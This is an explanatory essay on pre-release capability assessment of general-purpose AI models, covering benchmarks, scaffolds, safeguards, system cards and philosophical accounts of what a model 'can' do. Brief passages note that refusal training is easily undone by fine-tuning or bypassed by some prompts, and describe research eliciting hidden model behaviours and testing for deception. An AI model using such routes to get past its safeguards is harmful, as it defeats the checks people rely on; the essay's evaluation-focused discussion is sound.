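# Why AI developers measure what a new model can do, apart from how well it does a given task

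## General-purpose models and the tests made before release

A general-purpose AI model can do many different kinds of work. The same model can translate a letter, find a fault in a computer program, explain a tax rule and plan a chemistry experiment, and its users decide which of these it does. The companies that build the most advanced models, called frontier developers, test each new model before they release it. Some tests resemble a customer's job, while others cover work that the developer hopes nobody will attempt, such as breaking into a computer network. Developers run the second kind to estimate what the model can do, since a score on one task measures only a small part of that.

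The European Commission explains that under the EU's AI Act a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. How the company sells it makes no difference. *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage in the Act, distinguishes the model from the AI system that contains it. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The tests described here are mostly tests of the model, though a model always runs with some software around it.

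### How a model comes to be general

Most earlier AI systems did one task. A spam filter takes in an email and classifies it, and a Go program takes in a board position and can only output a move. Once the Go program's makers had measured how strongly it played, by matches against people or other programs, they had measured everything it could do. People could still misuse a spam filter or trust it too much, but no one had to test it for unrelated abilities, such as knowledge of virology.

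Developers make general-purpose models in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of material, much of it from the public internet. In pre-training, a language model processes this text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, trained only to predict. But the text includes court judgments, mathematical proofs, program code and laboratory protocols, and predicting these well requires some grasp of each subject. The model therefore develops many abilities together, and developers do not set the level of each one.

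Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer passes an automatic check. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run, rather than from larger models alone.

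Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly describes how the company trained these models. Anthropic used public web pages, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. This process does not limit a general model to one job. A polite assistant for office work may still retain knowledge of virology unless the developer filtered it out of the training data or trained it away afterwards.

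### A bank sorts its complaints

Miriam Vogel, who runs the organisation EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy models they did not build. In an invented example, a bank receives thousands of written complaints a week and wants each one to reach the right department. It collects 2,000 old complaints that its staff have already sorted, runs them through a newly released model, and finds that the model picks the same category as the staff 96% of the time.

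The bank now knows a good deal:

- Roughly 40 complaints in every thousand will go to the wrong desk, as long as new complaints resemble the old ones.
- It has 80 errors to read, from which it can see which categories the model confuses.
- It has a running time and a bill for 2,000 complaints.
- It can run its present method on the same complaints and see which does better.

For the bank's purposes that may be enough. If it sent the 96% to the model's developer, however, the developer would still not know most of what it needs to know before a release:

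- Can the model write and repair large programs, working for hours with nobody watching?
- In biology, could it help a person with basic training to make a dangerous agent, or does it only repeat what is in textbooks?
- Could it run a campaign to change people's political opinions? Anthropic tried this with a version of Mythos 5.1 and called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.
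- Can it find a flaw in widely used software and write an attack that exploits it?

The developer can't answer any of these questions from the 96% score. The score does show that the model can read ordinary English and follow an instruction. But a small, cheap model might score the same as one that can break into a web browser, because handling a complaint about a card fee doesn't require that skill. The developer would have learned little more from a score of 99%.

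The developer, in turn, could not have predicted the bank's 96% even with all of its own test results, because it had never seen the bank's complaints or its list of departments.

### Benchmarks, scaffolds and safeguards

Much of the developer's evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let people compare models with one another and over time. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for product teams, describes a well-known one called SWE-bench Verified. The model receives reported faults from popular projects in the programming language Python, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, mentions LAB-Bench in its *Frontier Capability Assessments*. LAB-Bench consists of practical research tasks.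 The bank's 2,000 sorted complaints make a small private benchmark for one job.

A scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The bank's scaffold needs only a few lines of code to put each complaint into a prompt and read off the category. A programming test needs much more, because the model has to open files, run commands and recover from its mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a scaffold that retries failed actions and tracks progress, but never finish it in a simpler one. The bank's scaffold could not have brought out the model's programming skill even if someone there had tested for it.

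Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop people from using a model's capability for harm. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ sharply in what they will do. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. It kept this arrangement for version 5.2, released in November 2026.

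Safeguards can affect test results enough to hide a change in what a model can do. Anthropic found its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but about equal with them on. A customer who moved from one model to the other would have noticed little difference in hacking ability, but Anthropic could detect the difference because it could switch the safeguards off.

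### Where developers publish the results

A system card is a developer's report on the tests made on a model around its release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, the handling of harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts through tools, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), its welfare, and its capabilities. The capabilities chapter has results for software engineering, mathematics, office documents, legal work, health care and several other fields, but not for sorting a bank's complaints. Where the difference matters, Anthropic states whether it tested Mythos, to see the underlying ability, or Fable, to see what an ordinary user would get.

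A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. In it, the developer names capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards or other action, and says how it will test for them. The Frontier Model Forum lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. The first version came out in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Developers publish the framework before releasing a model and the system card at release, so a reader can compare the two.

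### Who asks which question, and when

Developers have to find out what a model can do before they release it. Some testing begins during training, on saved copies of the unfinished model, though the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned. According to the Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations, developers usually look for the upper limit of a dangerous capability after the model has learned to follow instructions but before they add safeguards. They then test again with the safeguards in place, and once more if they change the training data or add a tool.

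OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader conclusion, which may also draw on interviews and documents. A pre-deployment capability assessment is an assessment in this sense, because the developer has to run many tests and then judge what the results show as a whole.

Outside specialists also test models before release. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 tests itself, but also gave external evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before the public did. It wants access much earlier, because developers use new models internally long before they sell them.

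The term "safety evaluation" causes confusion because its scope varies. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for tests of both dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and contrasts these with commercial evaluations, which typically look at performance. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for tests of whether a model tends to cause or contribute to harm, and excludes tests of specific capabilities. A model that could explain how to make a poison but reliably declined to do so would pass a safety evaluation in this narrower sense, but a capability test would still count its ability.

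After a model's release, customers need to know whether it does their job well enough for its price. Anthropic advises them to build tests that "mirror your real-world task distribution", including unusual cases. In its guide for product teams, it suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, then tracking error rates, speed and cost per task on the same set. When a new model appears, a team with such a set can decide within days whether to switch, instead of spending weeks on testing.

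A bank choosing a model to sort complaints has to consider price, which is irrelevant to a capability assessment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a complaint with its instructions comes to 500 tokens and the answer to 20, each complaint costs about half a cent to process, and 100,000 cost $480. At 96% accuracy, 4,000 of those go to the wrong department. If a clerk needs five minutes to redirect each one, correcting them takes more than 330 hours, which costs the bank far more than the model does. A cheaper model with 95% accuracy would save at most $480 and add about 83 hours of clerical work.

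If the cheaper model also scored 96%, the bank should buy it, and it could make that choice without knowing how capable either model is in biology. Anthropic (2026) presents Claude Sonnet 5.5 as roughly this kind of option, faster and less expensive than Claude Opus 5.5 and strongest at "well-scoped everyday tasks".

Developers run task evaluations too, because they also sell finished products and need to know whether they work. Anthropic built tests for Claude Code, its programming tool, starting with narrow matters such as whether answers were concise and file edits were correct. These were the same kind of evaluation as the bank's, except that the developer had chosen the task.

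## What it means to say that a model can do something

Most of the developer's questions in the bank example began with "can" or "could", words that people use loosely in everyday speech. A good swimmer can swim even when out of the water, while someone who once floated to safety by luck may not be able to. Here, a model's capability is what it would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so in a given test. Its performance is how well it does on a particular task in a particular setting. People disagree most about which conditions count as suitable.

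### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they do with it on a given occasion. Native speakers of English occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the correct past tense. They also get lost in "The cat that the dog that the boy fed bit ran away" because it overloads their working memory, even though they know the grammar. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

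Psychologists who study infants and animals use the distinction between performance and competence to design experiments. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes two cases with opposite results. Infants drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them an object floating in the air, they stared at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, so they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human household and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which gave the researchers much better grounds for saying that the ability was missing.

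Firestone wanted the same care in comparisons of people with machines. Image-recognition programs of the 2010s had to pick a label from a fixed list. They confidently labelled some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which suggested that they processed images in nothing like the way people do. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from similar labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Other failures remained even when the comparison was fair. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Neither sharper human eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain that gap.

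Chomsky's talk of knowledge fits a language model awkwardly. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid it by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe several ways in which a test can hide that capacity:

- The test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They often got better results by skipping the question and comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences.
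- The model may have too little computation. An experimental model had to complete a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for their jars. With a few internal steps it favoured the wrong word, and with more steps, on the same weights, it favoured the right one.
- Two mechanisms inside the network may interfere. One small network had already formed a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), but leftover memorised answers still spoiled its results.

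### Kevin and the Ming vases

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) turns this distinction into a definition of capability for AI models. Its running example is an invented man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

Before testing whether Kevin can tell genuine vases from forgeries, the tester has to decide what will count as doing so. Harding and Sharadin call this decision an operationalisation construct. It specifies queries, which are occasions for showing the ability, and a success condition for each query. The tester might hand Kevin one vase at a time and compare his verdict with the known answer, or ask him to list the features that identify a forgery. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers and the success condition is their correct sum. A benchmark is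 an operationalisation construct whose queries and success conditions are fixed.

A test may measure an ability badly. If the tester uses only Yuan dynasty vases, Kevin's results show how he would do with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They look for a test that seems suitable on its face and whose results agree with those of other tests of the same ability and differ from those of tests of other abilities. They also look for ecological validity, which means that the test resembles the setting in which people will use the ability. The bank's 2,000 old complaints have high ecological validity because new complaints will look much like them.

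The tester also has to separate Kevin from his surroundings. The light in the room, the time he gets for each vase and whether he may pick it up are background conditions. The boundary is less obvious with a language model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which scores every possible next token. The model's architecture and weights determine this function. Everything else is a background condition, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token, the prompt, any hidden instructions, the content filters and the tools.

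They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. They suggest counting whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test as part of the model, and they accept that very elaborate scaffolding may create a new model. In their view, fine-tuning always creates a new model because it changes the weights. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division in a scheme for describing tests. Evaluators record the model's name, version and architecture under one heading, and its settings, tools, interface and computing budget under another.

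### Three requirements and a definition

The crudest test would be to hand Kevin one vase and see what he says. Harding and Sharadin use this test's faults to identify three requirements for any good account of capability.

An account of what a model can do must require reliability, since a correct answer may be a lucky guess. In one thought experiment, a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text that a language model has ever produced, but nobody would say it is able to write that text.

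A definition of capability must also distinguish competence from performance. A person doesn't lose a skill when poor light makes it harder to use. Likewise, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another has the same capability both times.

The remaining requirement is that the success not be a coincidence. Kevin might have seen these vases before with their labels, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, a language model that follows an instruction to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found a serious case in BERT, an early language model. BERT scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely because it accepted conclusions that shared enough words with the premises. It scored worse on examples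 they wrote to make that shortcut give the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners already work with a simple definition, on which a model can do something if it does it reliably in some set of background conditions. This definition excludes lucky successes and allows for failures caused by poor conditions, such as bad lighting, but it doesn't exclude coincidence. They therefore add an idea that philosophers have used since the early twentieth century, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Roughly, their definition is that a model can do X if, in some set of background conditions, it succeeds at X reliably across the queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

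"Trying" is their shorthand for the part about the best explanation, and it requires no will or intention in the model. They judge an explanation by what it predicts when circumstances change, and that gives the tester something to do:

1. Change something that matters to the task. If the model is trying to do the task, its output should change.
2. Change something that doesn't matter to the task. The output should stay the same.

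When a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", a tester can use two checks to see whether it is trying to add. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will give a different answer. If the tester instead asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", its answer will stay the same. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first check, and one instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model whose totals are always one too low passes both checks, even though it can't add.

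To evaluate a model, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that isn't an attempt at the task. If a model receives 1,000 questions, declines 700, attempts 300 and gets 285 right, its ordinary score is 28.5%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the success rate among attempts is less reliable when the model makes fewer of them, especially if they cover only a narrow part of the task.

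### Five cases that test the definition

Suppose a tester asks a model for malware and it refuses. The refusal is an attempt to decline rather than to write malware, so the tester discards it and learns nothing about whether the model can write malware. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often, and that it still succeeds about as often when it does attempt them. They point out that this training changes the weights relatively little, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that some prompts bypass it.

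A perfect content filter is a different case, because it would prevent the system as a whole from ever producing the malware. Philosophers distinguish a generic ability, such as being able to hit a home run, from a specific one, such as being able to hit one on the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin add the deployment-specific ability, which a model has under the fixed conditions of a particular product. The filtered model keeps its generic ability to produce the malware but lacks the deployment-specific one. On this account, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same generic abilities, but their safeguards give them different deployment-specific abilities in cybersecurity.

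By this definition, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. The wording of the prompt is one of those conditions, so failure on a single badly worded prompt is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Harding and Sharadin note that prompts can help in two ways. A few worked examples can get the model to attempt the right task, and an instruction to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it does. Testers can rarely be sure they have found the best wording. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

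One success in a hundred attempts is not reliable, so under those conditions the model doesn't have the ability. It may have the ability under other conditions. For example, if a program can check the answers, a scaffold can let the model try again until one passes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A rare success may also be a sign that the model half knows something. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical terms and their code numbers learned a pair fastest if they already held it in some form but could not reliably produce it. The models had stopped learning new pairs of this kind by the tenth pass through the training data, but were still learning other pairs up to the twentieth. Harding and Sharadin allow that even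 a single success may be cause for concern if the act is harmful enough.

A model may also answer correctly because it memorised the answer from its training data. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so its score on them was weak evidence of causal reasoning. Testers can detect this by asking new questions, for which the model has no memorised answer. But memorisation may be enough for a particular job. If an auction house only handles vases that Kevin has already seen, he can detect forgeries there and is worth employing, so he has the deployment-specific ability without the generic one.

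The definition is hardest to apply when a model uses tools. Lewis and Mitchell gave language models letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet and took the drop in their scores as evidence that the models could not reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles required counting letters, which models at the time did badly unless they could run Python code. If the claim is about analogy, the tester should allow Python, because it only removes an unrelated obstacle. If the claim is about counting, Python does what the model is supposed to do itself. The tester therefore has to specify which ability is in question and whether the tool is one of the conditions. "It can count letters with Python" and "it can count letters" are separate claims, and a report should make clear which one it supports.

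### Why failure proves less than success

Under this definition, a model only has to succeed in one set of conditions, so success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that reliably succeeds in one set-up has the capability, provided the tester has ruled out coincidence, but a model that fails there may still succeed in a set-up nobody has tried. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden capability and a model without it can produce exactly the same results before any further training.

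Researchers often apply this caution only to high scores. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers are quick to doubt whether a high score shows real competence but tend to accept a low score as proof that the model lacks it. The two suspect that this habit comes from a reasonable wish not to attribute human qualities to machines too easily.

Failure is still some evidence that an ability is missing, and the evidence is stronger when the conditions are more varied and favourable. That is why researchers learned more from Nim's failure to learn sign language than from his failure to speak. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) applies Harding and Sharadin's account to other artificial systems, such as swarms of robots, and recommends a battery of tasks for each ability. With only one task, a system can fail despite having the ability, or pass by using a narrow trick.

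A developer can demonstrate that a model is able to write a working attack, but it can never show as firmly that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because testers can only establish that the model didn't do something under the conditions they tried. This is why developers put work into elicitation, the effort to bring out the best a model can do.

### How far the conditions can stretch

If success under any one set of conditions is enough, someone can object that a model is capable of almost anything, since a prompt might contain all the answers. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that copies those answers isn't attempting the task, so those conditions don't count.

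A result in theoretical computer science makes the objection harder to answer. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one fixed transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt is in effect a program that the transformer runs. If the prompt spelled out how to add, the model's output would depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing, so the model would pass the test for trying. By the definition, this single model would then have every computable skill, even though the writer of the prompt had supplied nearly all of each skill.

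There are good reasons to doubt that this result applies to ordinary models. The proof relies on a specially constructed transformer and doesn't show whether anyone could find the prompts. Yu and colleagues also proved that prompts of manageable length can't make a model with fixed weights solve every task. When a prompt is far longer than the task, the model will probably copy the same answer from the prompt for all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. That answer doesn't change when the question changes in ways that matter, so it fails Harding and Sharadin's first check. Yu and colleagues found that a prompt's success on a sample carries over to new questions only if the sample is large compared with the prompt.

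A better reply is to treat capability as a matter of degree and measure how much help the model needed. In a note, Harding and Sharadin themselves propose the computing power spent on fine-tuning as a rough measure of how hard a capability is to bring out. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) applies a similar idea. A soft prompt is a string of adjustable numbers placed before the input, which a training procedure tunes while the model's weights stay fixed. A model needed only a very short soft prompt to repeat a single token, but in chess it was still improving when the prompt was hundreds of tokens long.

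Donoway and colleagues measure the help in bits. During fine-tuning they record how badly the model predicts each answer just before it learns from it, and subtract how badly the finished model predicts new answers. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the model's error on the first training example, ℓₙ its error on the last, and L the finished model's average error on examples it hasn't seen. Suppose the task consists of yes-or-no questions. The model starts by guessing, with an error of 1 bit per answer, and ends with an error of 0.1 bits. If the error drops to 0.1 after ten examples, the total is 9 bits, and the training has probably just unlocked something already there. If the error falls evenly over 5,000 examples, the total is 2,250 bits, and the training has more likely taught the model something new.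 These numbers are invented, and the paper works with simplified models, so it gives a way to measure the difference but no agreed line between unlocking and teaching.

Another approach is to measure how much of the network has to change for a behaviour to appear. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers tested this on Gemma, an open model known to express distress. Fine-tuning 5% of the adjustable parameters brought out the distress about as strongly as fine-tuning all of them, while teaching the model to answer in Greek or to mention birds took at least 25%. But Gemma could probably write Greek already, so the method seems better at finding hidden habits than hidden abilities.

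None of this identifies the point at which helping a model do a task becomes teaching it to do the task. A capability claim is more useful if it states the conditions, for example that a model can do a task with a one-page prompt and a code tool, but without further training.

### Objections to "trying"

Harding and Sharadin list several weaknesses in their test. It can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in every condition, such as real understanding of language and a very refined sensitivity to which words occur together. In a task like translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so there is nothing to use for the second check. Behaviour alone may also never show which explanation is best. They reply that the two checks are only one way to apply the definition, and that researchers may also have to examine the computation inside the model.

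Harding and Sharadin also discuss a counterexample. Suppose training worked so well that a model would never attempt hate speech, whatever anyone did to it. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Philosophers discuss a similar human case, in which a dancer would dance if she tried but is too nervous to try. The standard fix is to require that some action open to the agent would lead to success. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin treat an action as open in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Under this requirement, a perfectly trained model would lack the ability. Real training falls well short of this, so for now the case is hypothetical.

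### What a score takes for granted

The definition assumes that somebody has already chosen a construct, and that choice is easy for two-digit addition but much harder for "reasoning". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three views from psychology on what ties a test to an ability. On the causal view, the ability must exist inside the test-taker and produce the scores. Freiesleben finds this view hard to defend for language models because studies of their internal mechanisms have mostly explained narrow behaviours. On the inferential view, the evidence must support the conclusions that people draw from a score, but this does little to define reasoning.

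Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 view that an ability gets its meaning from a network of relations to other abilities and tasks. Reasoning, for example, should go together with success at continuing number sequences and solving logic puzzles, and to some degree with working memory. Researchers should write this network down before they build a benchmark. The available networks describe people, and Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ. Freiesleben would still start with the human one, because readers will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

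Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score assumes a theory of capability. Someone who reports average accuracy assumes that all questions are equally informative and that errors are random. Other theories give more weight to hard questions or treat capability as a set of separate skills, some of which depend on others, and one uses the time taken to answer.

To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the same answers under four theories. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but received a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions. Estimates of social reasoning shifted even more. In one analysis, poor film recommendations counted only against a model's social reasoning. When the researchers added world knowledge as a separate skill, poor recommendations counted partly against that skill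 instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

They also doubt that a model's errors are random, because the errors change with wording, settings and context. In a simplified form of their equation, the result on a question is the sum of the model's true level, a shift due to the wording, and random noise. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, so the true level can't be separated from the shift. Rewording each question several times helps, though no one knows the full range of natural wordings.

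Some engineers would answer that a benchmark is a quick tool for improving models, and that a plain average is good enough if it tracks later results. Others care only whether a score predicts what happens in use. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes, but reply that scores rest on assumptions whether or not anyone states them, and that these assumptions mislead people once a score is used beyond its original purpose. They ask evaluators to fill in a short card stating what a higher score means, which skills the tasks share, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory.

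Their argument also applies to Harding and Sharadin's definition, because it favours the best conditions over typical ones. Suppose five equally natural wordings of the same questions give success rates of 90%, 60%, 60%, 50% and 40%. If capability is the average over natural wordings, as in Jo and Wilson's simplest model, the estimate is 60%. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the tester should use the best wording, which gives 90%, provided that the answers are real attempts and the result holds up on new questions. A company whose customers type their own questions should expect a success rate near 60%, while a developer worried about a determined user searching for the best wording should plan for 90%.

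## Task scores and capability profiles

The bank's 96% describes how one model did on one set of complaints. To learn anything about how the model would do on other work, a tester has to infer the abilities behind its scores. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which uses the pattern of the system's successes and failures to infer the abilities that explain them.

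Burden's example is a program that finds its way through mazes. A tester who reports that it solved 80% of the mazes in a test has evaluated its performance, but that score could come from a bad program on tiny mazes or a very good one on enormous mazes. To measure capability, the tester would vary the size of the mazes and report the largest size the program reliably solves. Adding a thousand tiny mazes to the test would raise the score but wouldn't change the largest size the program can reliably solve.

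Capability-oriented evaluation takes more work, because the tester has to know what makes a task hard. For mazes, size is an obvious candidate, but the layout of the walls matters too. The tester also has to rule out shortcuts like BERT's. Burden imagines a program that can't recognise a favourable opinion but scores well on a benchmark of film reviews by looking up each film's average rating online.

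### Specialised and general systems

*AI Evaluation*, a 2014 lecture by the Valencia computer scientist Hernández-Orallo, traces the two styles of evaluation to two old definitions of the field. John McCarthy defined artificial intelligence as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, while Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Most researchers followed Minsky in practice, so they tested whether a system did its task well and didn't need to ask whether it was intelligent.

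A task score suits a system built for one task. Its makers know the task and can put a great deal of knowledge about it into the program by hand. Hernández-Orallo even suggests that it was the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue, using a powerful machine, that defeated Garry Kasparov.

An assistant or a household robot is different, because its users will give it jobs that its makers never saw. Hernández-Orallo describes this branch of AI as the attempt to build machines that can handle tasks nobody prepared them for. No collection of known tasks can directly test this ability. The lecture therefore recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. Hernández-Orallo's journal article *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016) develops the same argument.

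On this account, an ability is a property that lets an individual do well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient. Driving, for instance, needs spatial ability, but a person with excellent spatial ability may still be unable to drive.

Regulators have the same difficulty. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that it is obvious what to test in a task-specific system, since the evaluator knows what inputs it will receive and what outputs it should produce. With a general-purpose system, evaluators have to test broad properties instead, such as reasoning or linguistic understanding.

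The division is not absolute. Hernández-Orallo allows for a gradual scale from specific to general classes of task, and a general model can be used for only one job, as the bank's is.

### Two models that tie at 70%

Most benchmark scores are averages. Hernández-Orallo writes the average as

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where π is the system, μ is one task, E[R(π, μ)] is the result to expect from the system on that task, and p(μ) is the task's share of the test. The score therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the system, and the mix is the tester's choice.

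In a hypothetical example, models A and B take a test of 100 questions, of which 50 mainly need knowledge and 50 mainly need reasoning. Model A gets 45 knowledge questions and 25 reasoning questions right, while model B gets 25 knowledge questions and 45 reasoning questions right. Both score 70%, so a league table would show a tie despite their different strengths.

Two customers now use the models on questions of the same difficulty but with a different mix of question types. One runs a medical reference service, where 80% of the questions ask for facts. The other checks the logic of contracts, and only 20% of its questions ask for facts.

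| Share of knowledge questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the original test) | 70% | 70% |
| 80% (medical reference) | 82% | 58% |
| 20% (contracts) | 58% | 82% |

For the medical service, model A scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and model B scores 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. The models' scores now differ by 24 points, though neither model has changed.

Nobody could have worked this out from the two scores of 70%. An average of 70% could come from success rates of 70% and 70%, 90% and 50%, or 40% and 100%. A customer who knew only the average could not rule out any score from 52% to 88% on the medical questions. Testing with more questions in the same mix would make the 70% more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

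Separate scores for knowledge and reasoning solve the problem as long as the new questions are as hard as the old ones. They usually aren't, so a tester also needs a way to measure difficulty.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Burden, tried to supply one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The figures here come from the preprint, released in March 2025. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

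The researchers rate each question on 18 scales, one for each kind of demand it can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, spatial reasoning, and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge: natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday matters. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, are there because a question can be hard or easy for reasons that have little to do with any ability:

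- Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared in books or online. A model may simply have memorised a common one.
- Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten easy sums that must all be correct are harder than one, though they require no better arithmetic. If a model gets each sum right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

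Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three sample questions for each level. A classic test for children asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This question might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. For knowledge, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. The researchers noticed that about one person in ten could answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question, and so on. They used this as a rule of thumb to keep levels comparable across the scales.

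They applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours to rate them all. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. They showed it one rubric and one question at a time and told it to reason step by step before giving a level.

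To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of 900, with three people rating each one. Their agreement before any discussion averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. They then met to settle the larger differences, and GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86. The lowest figure for any scale was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

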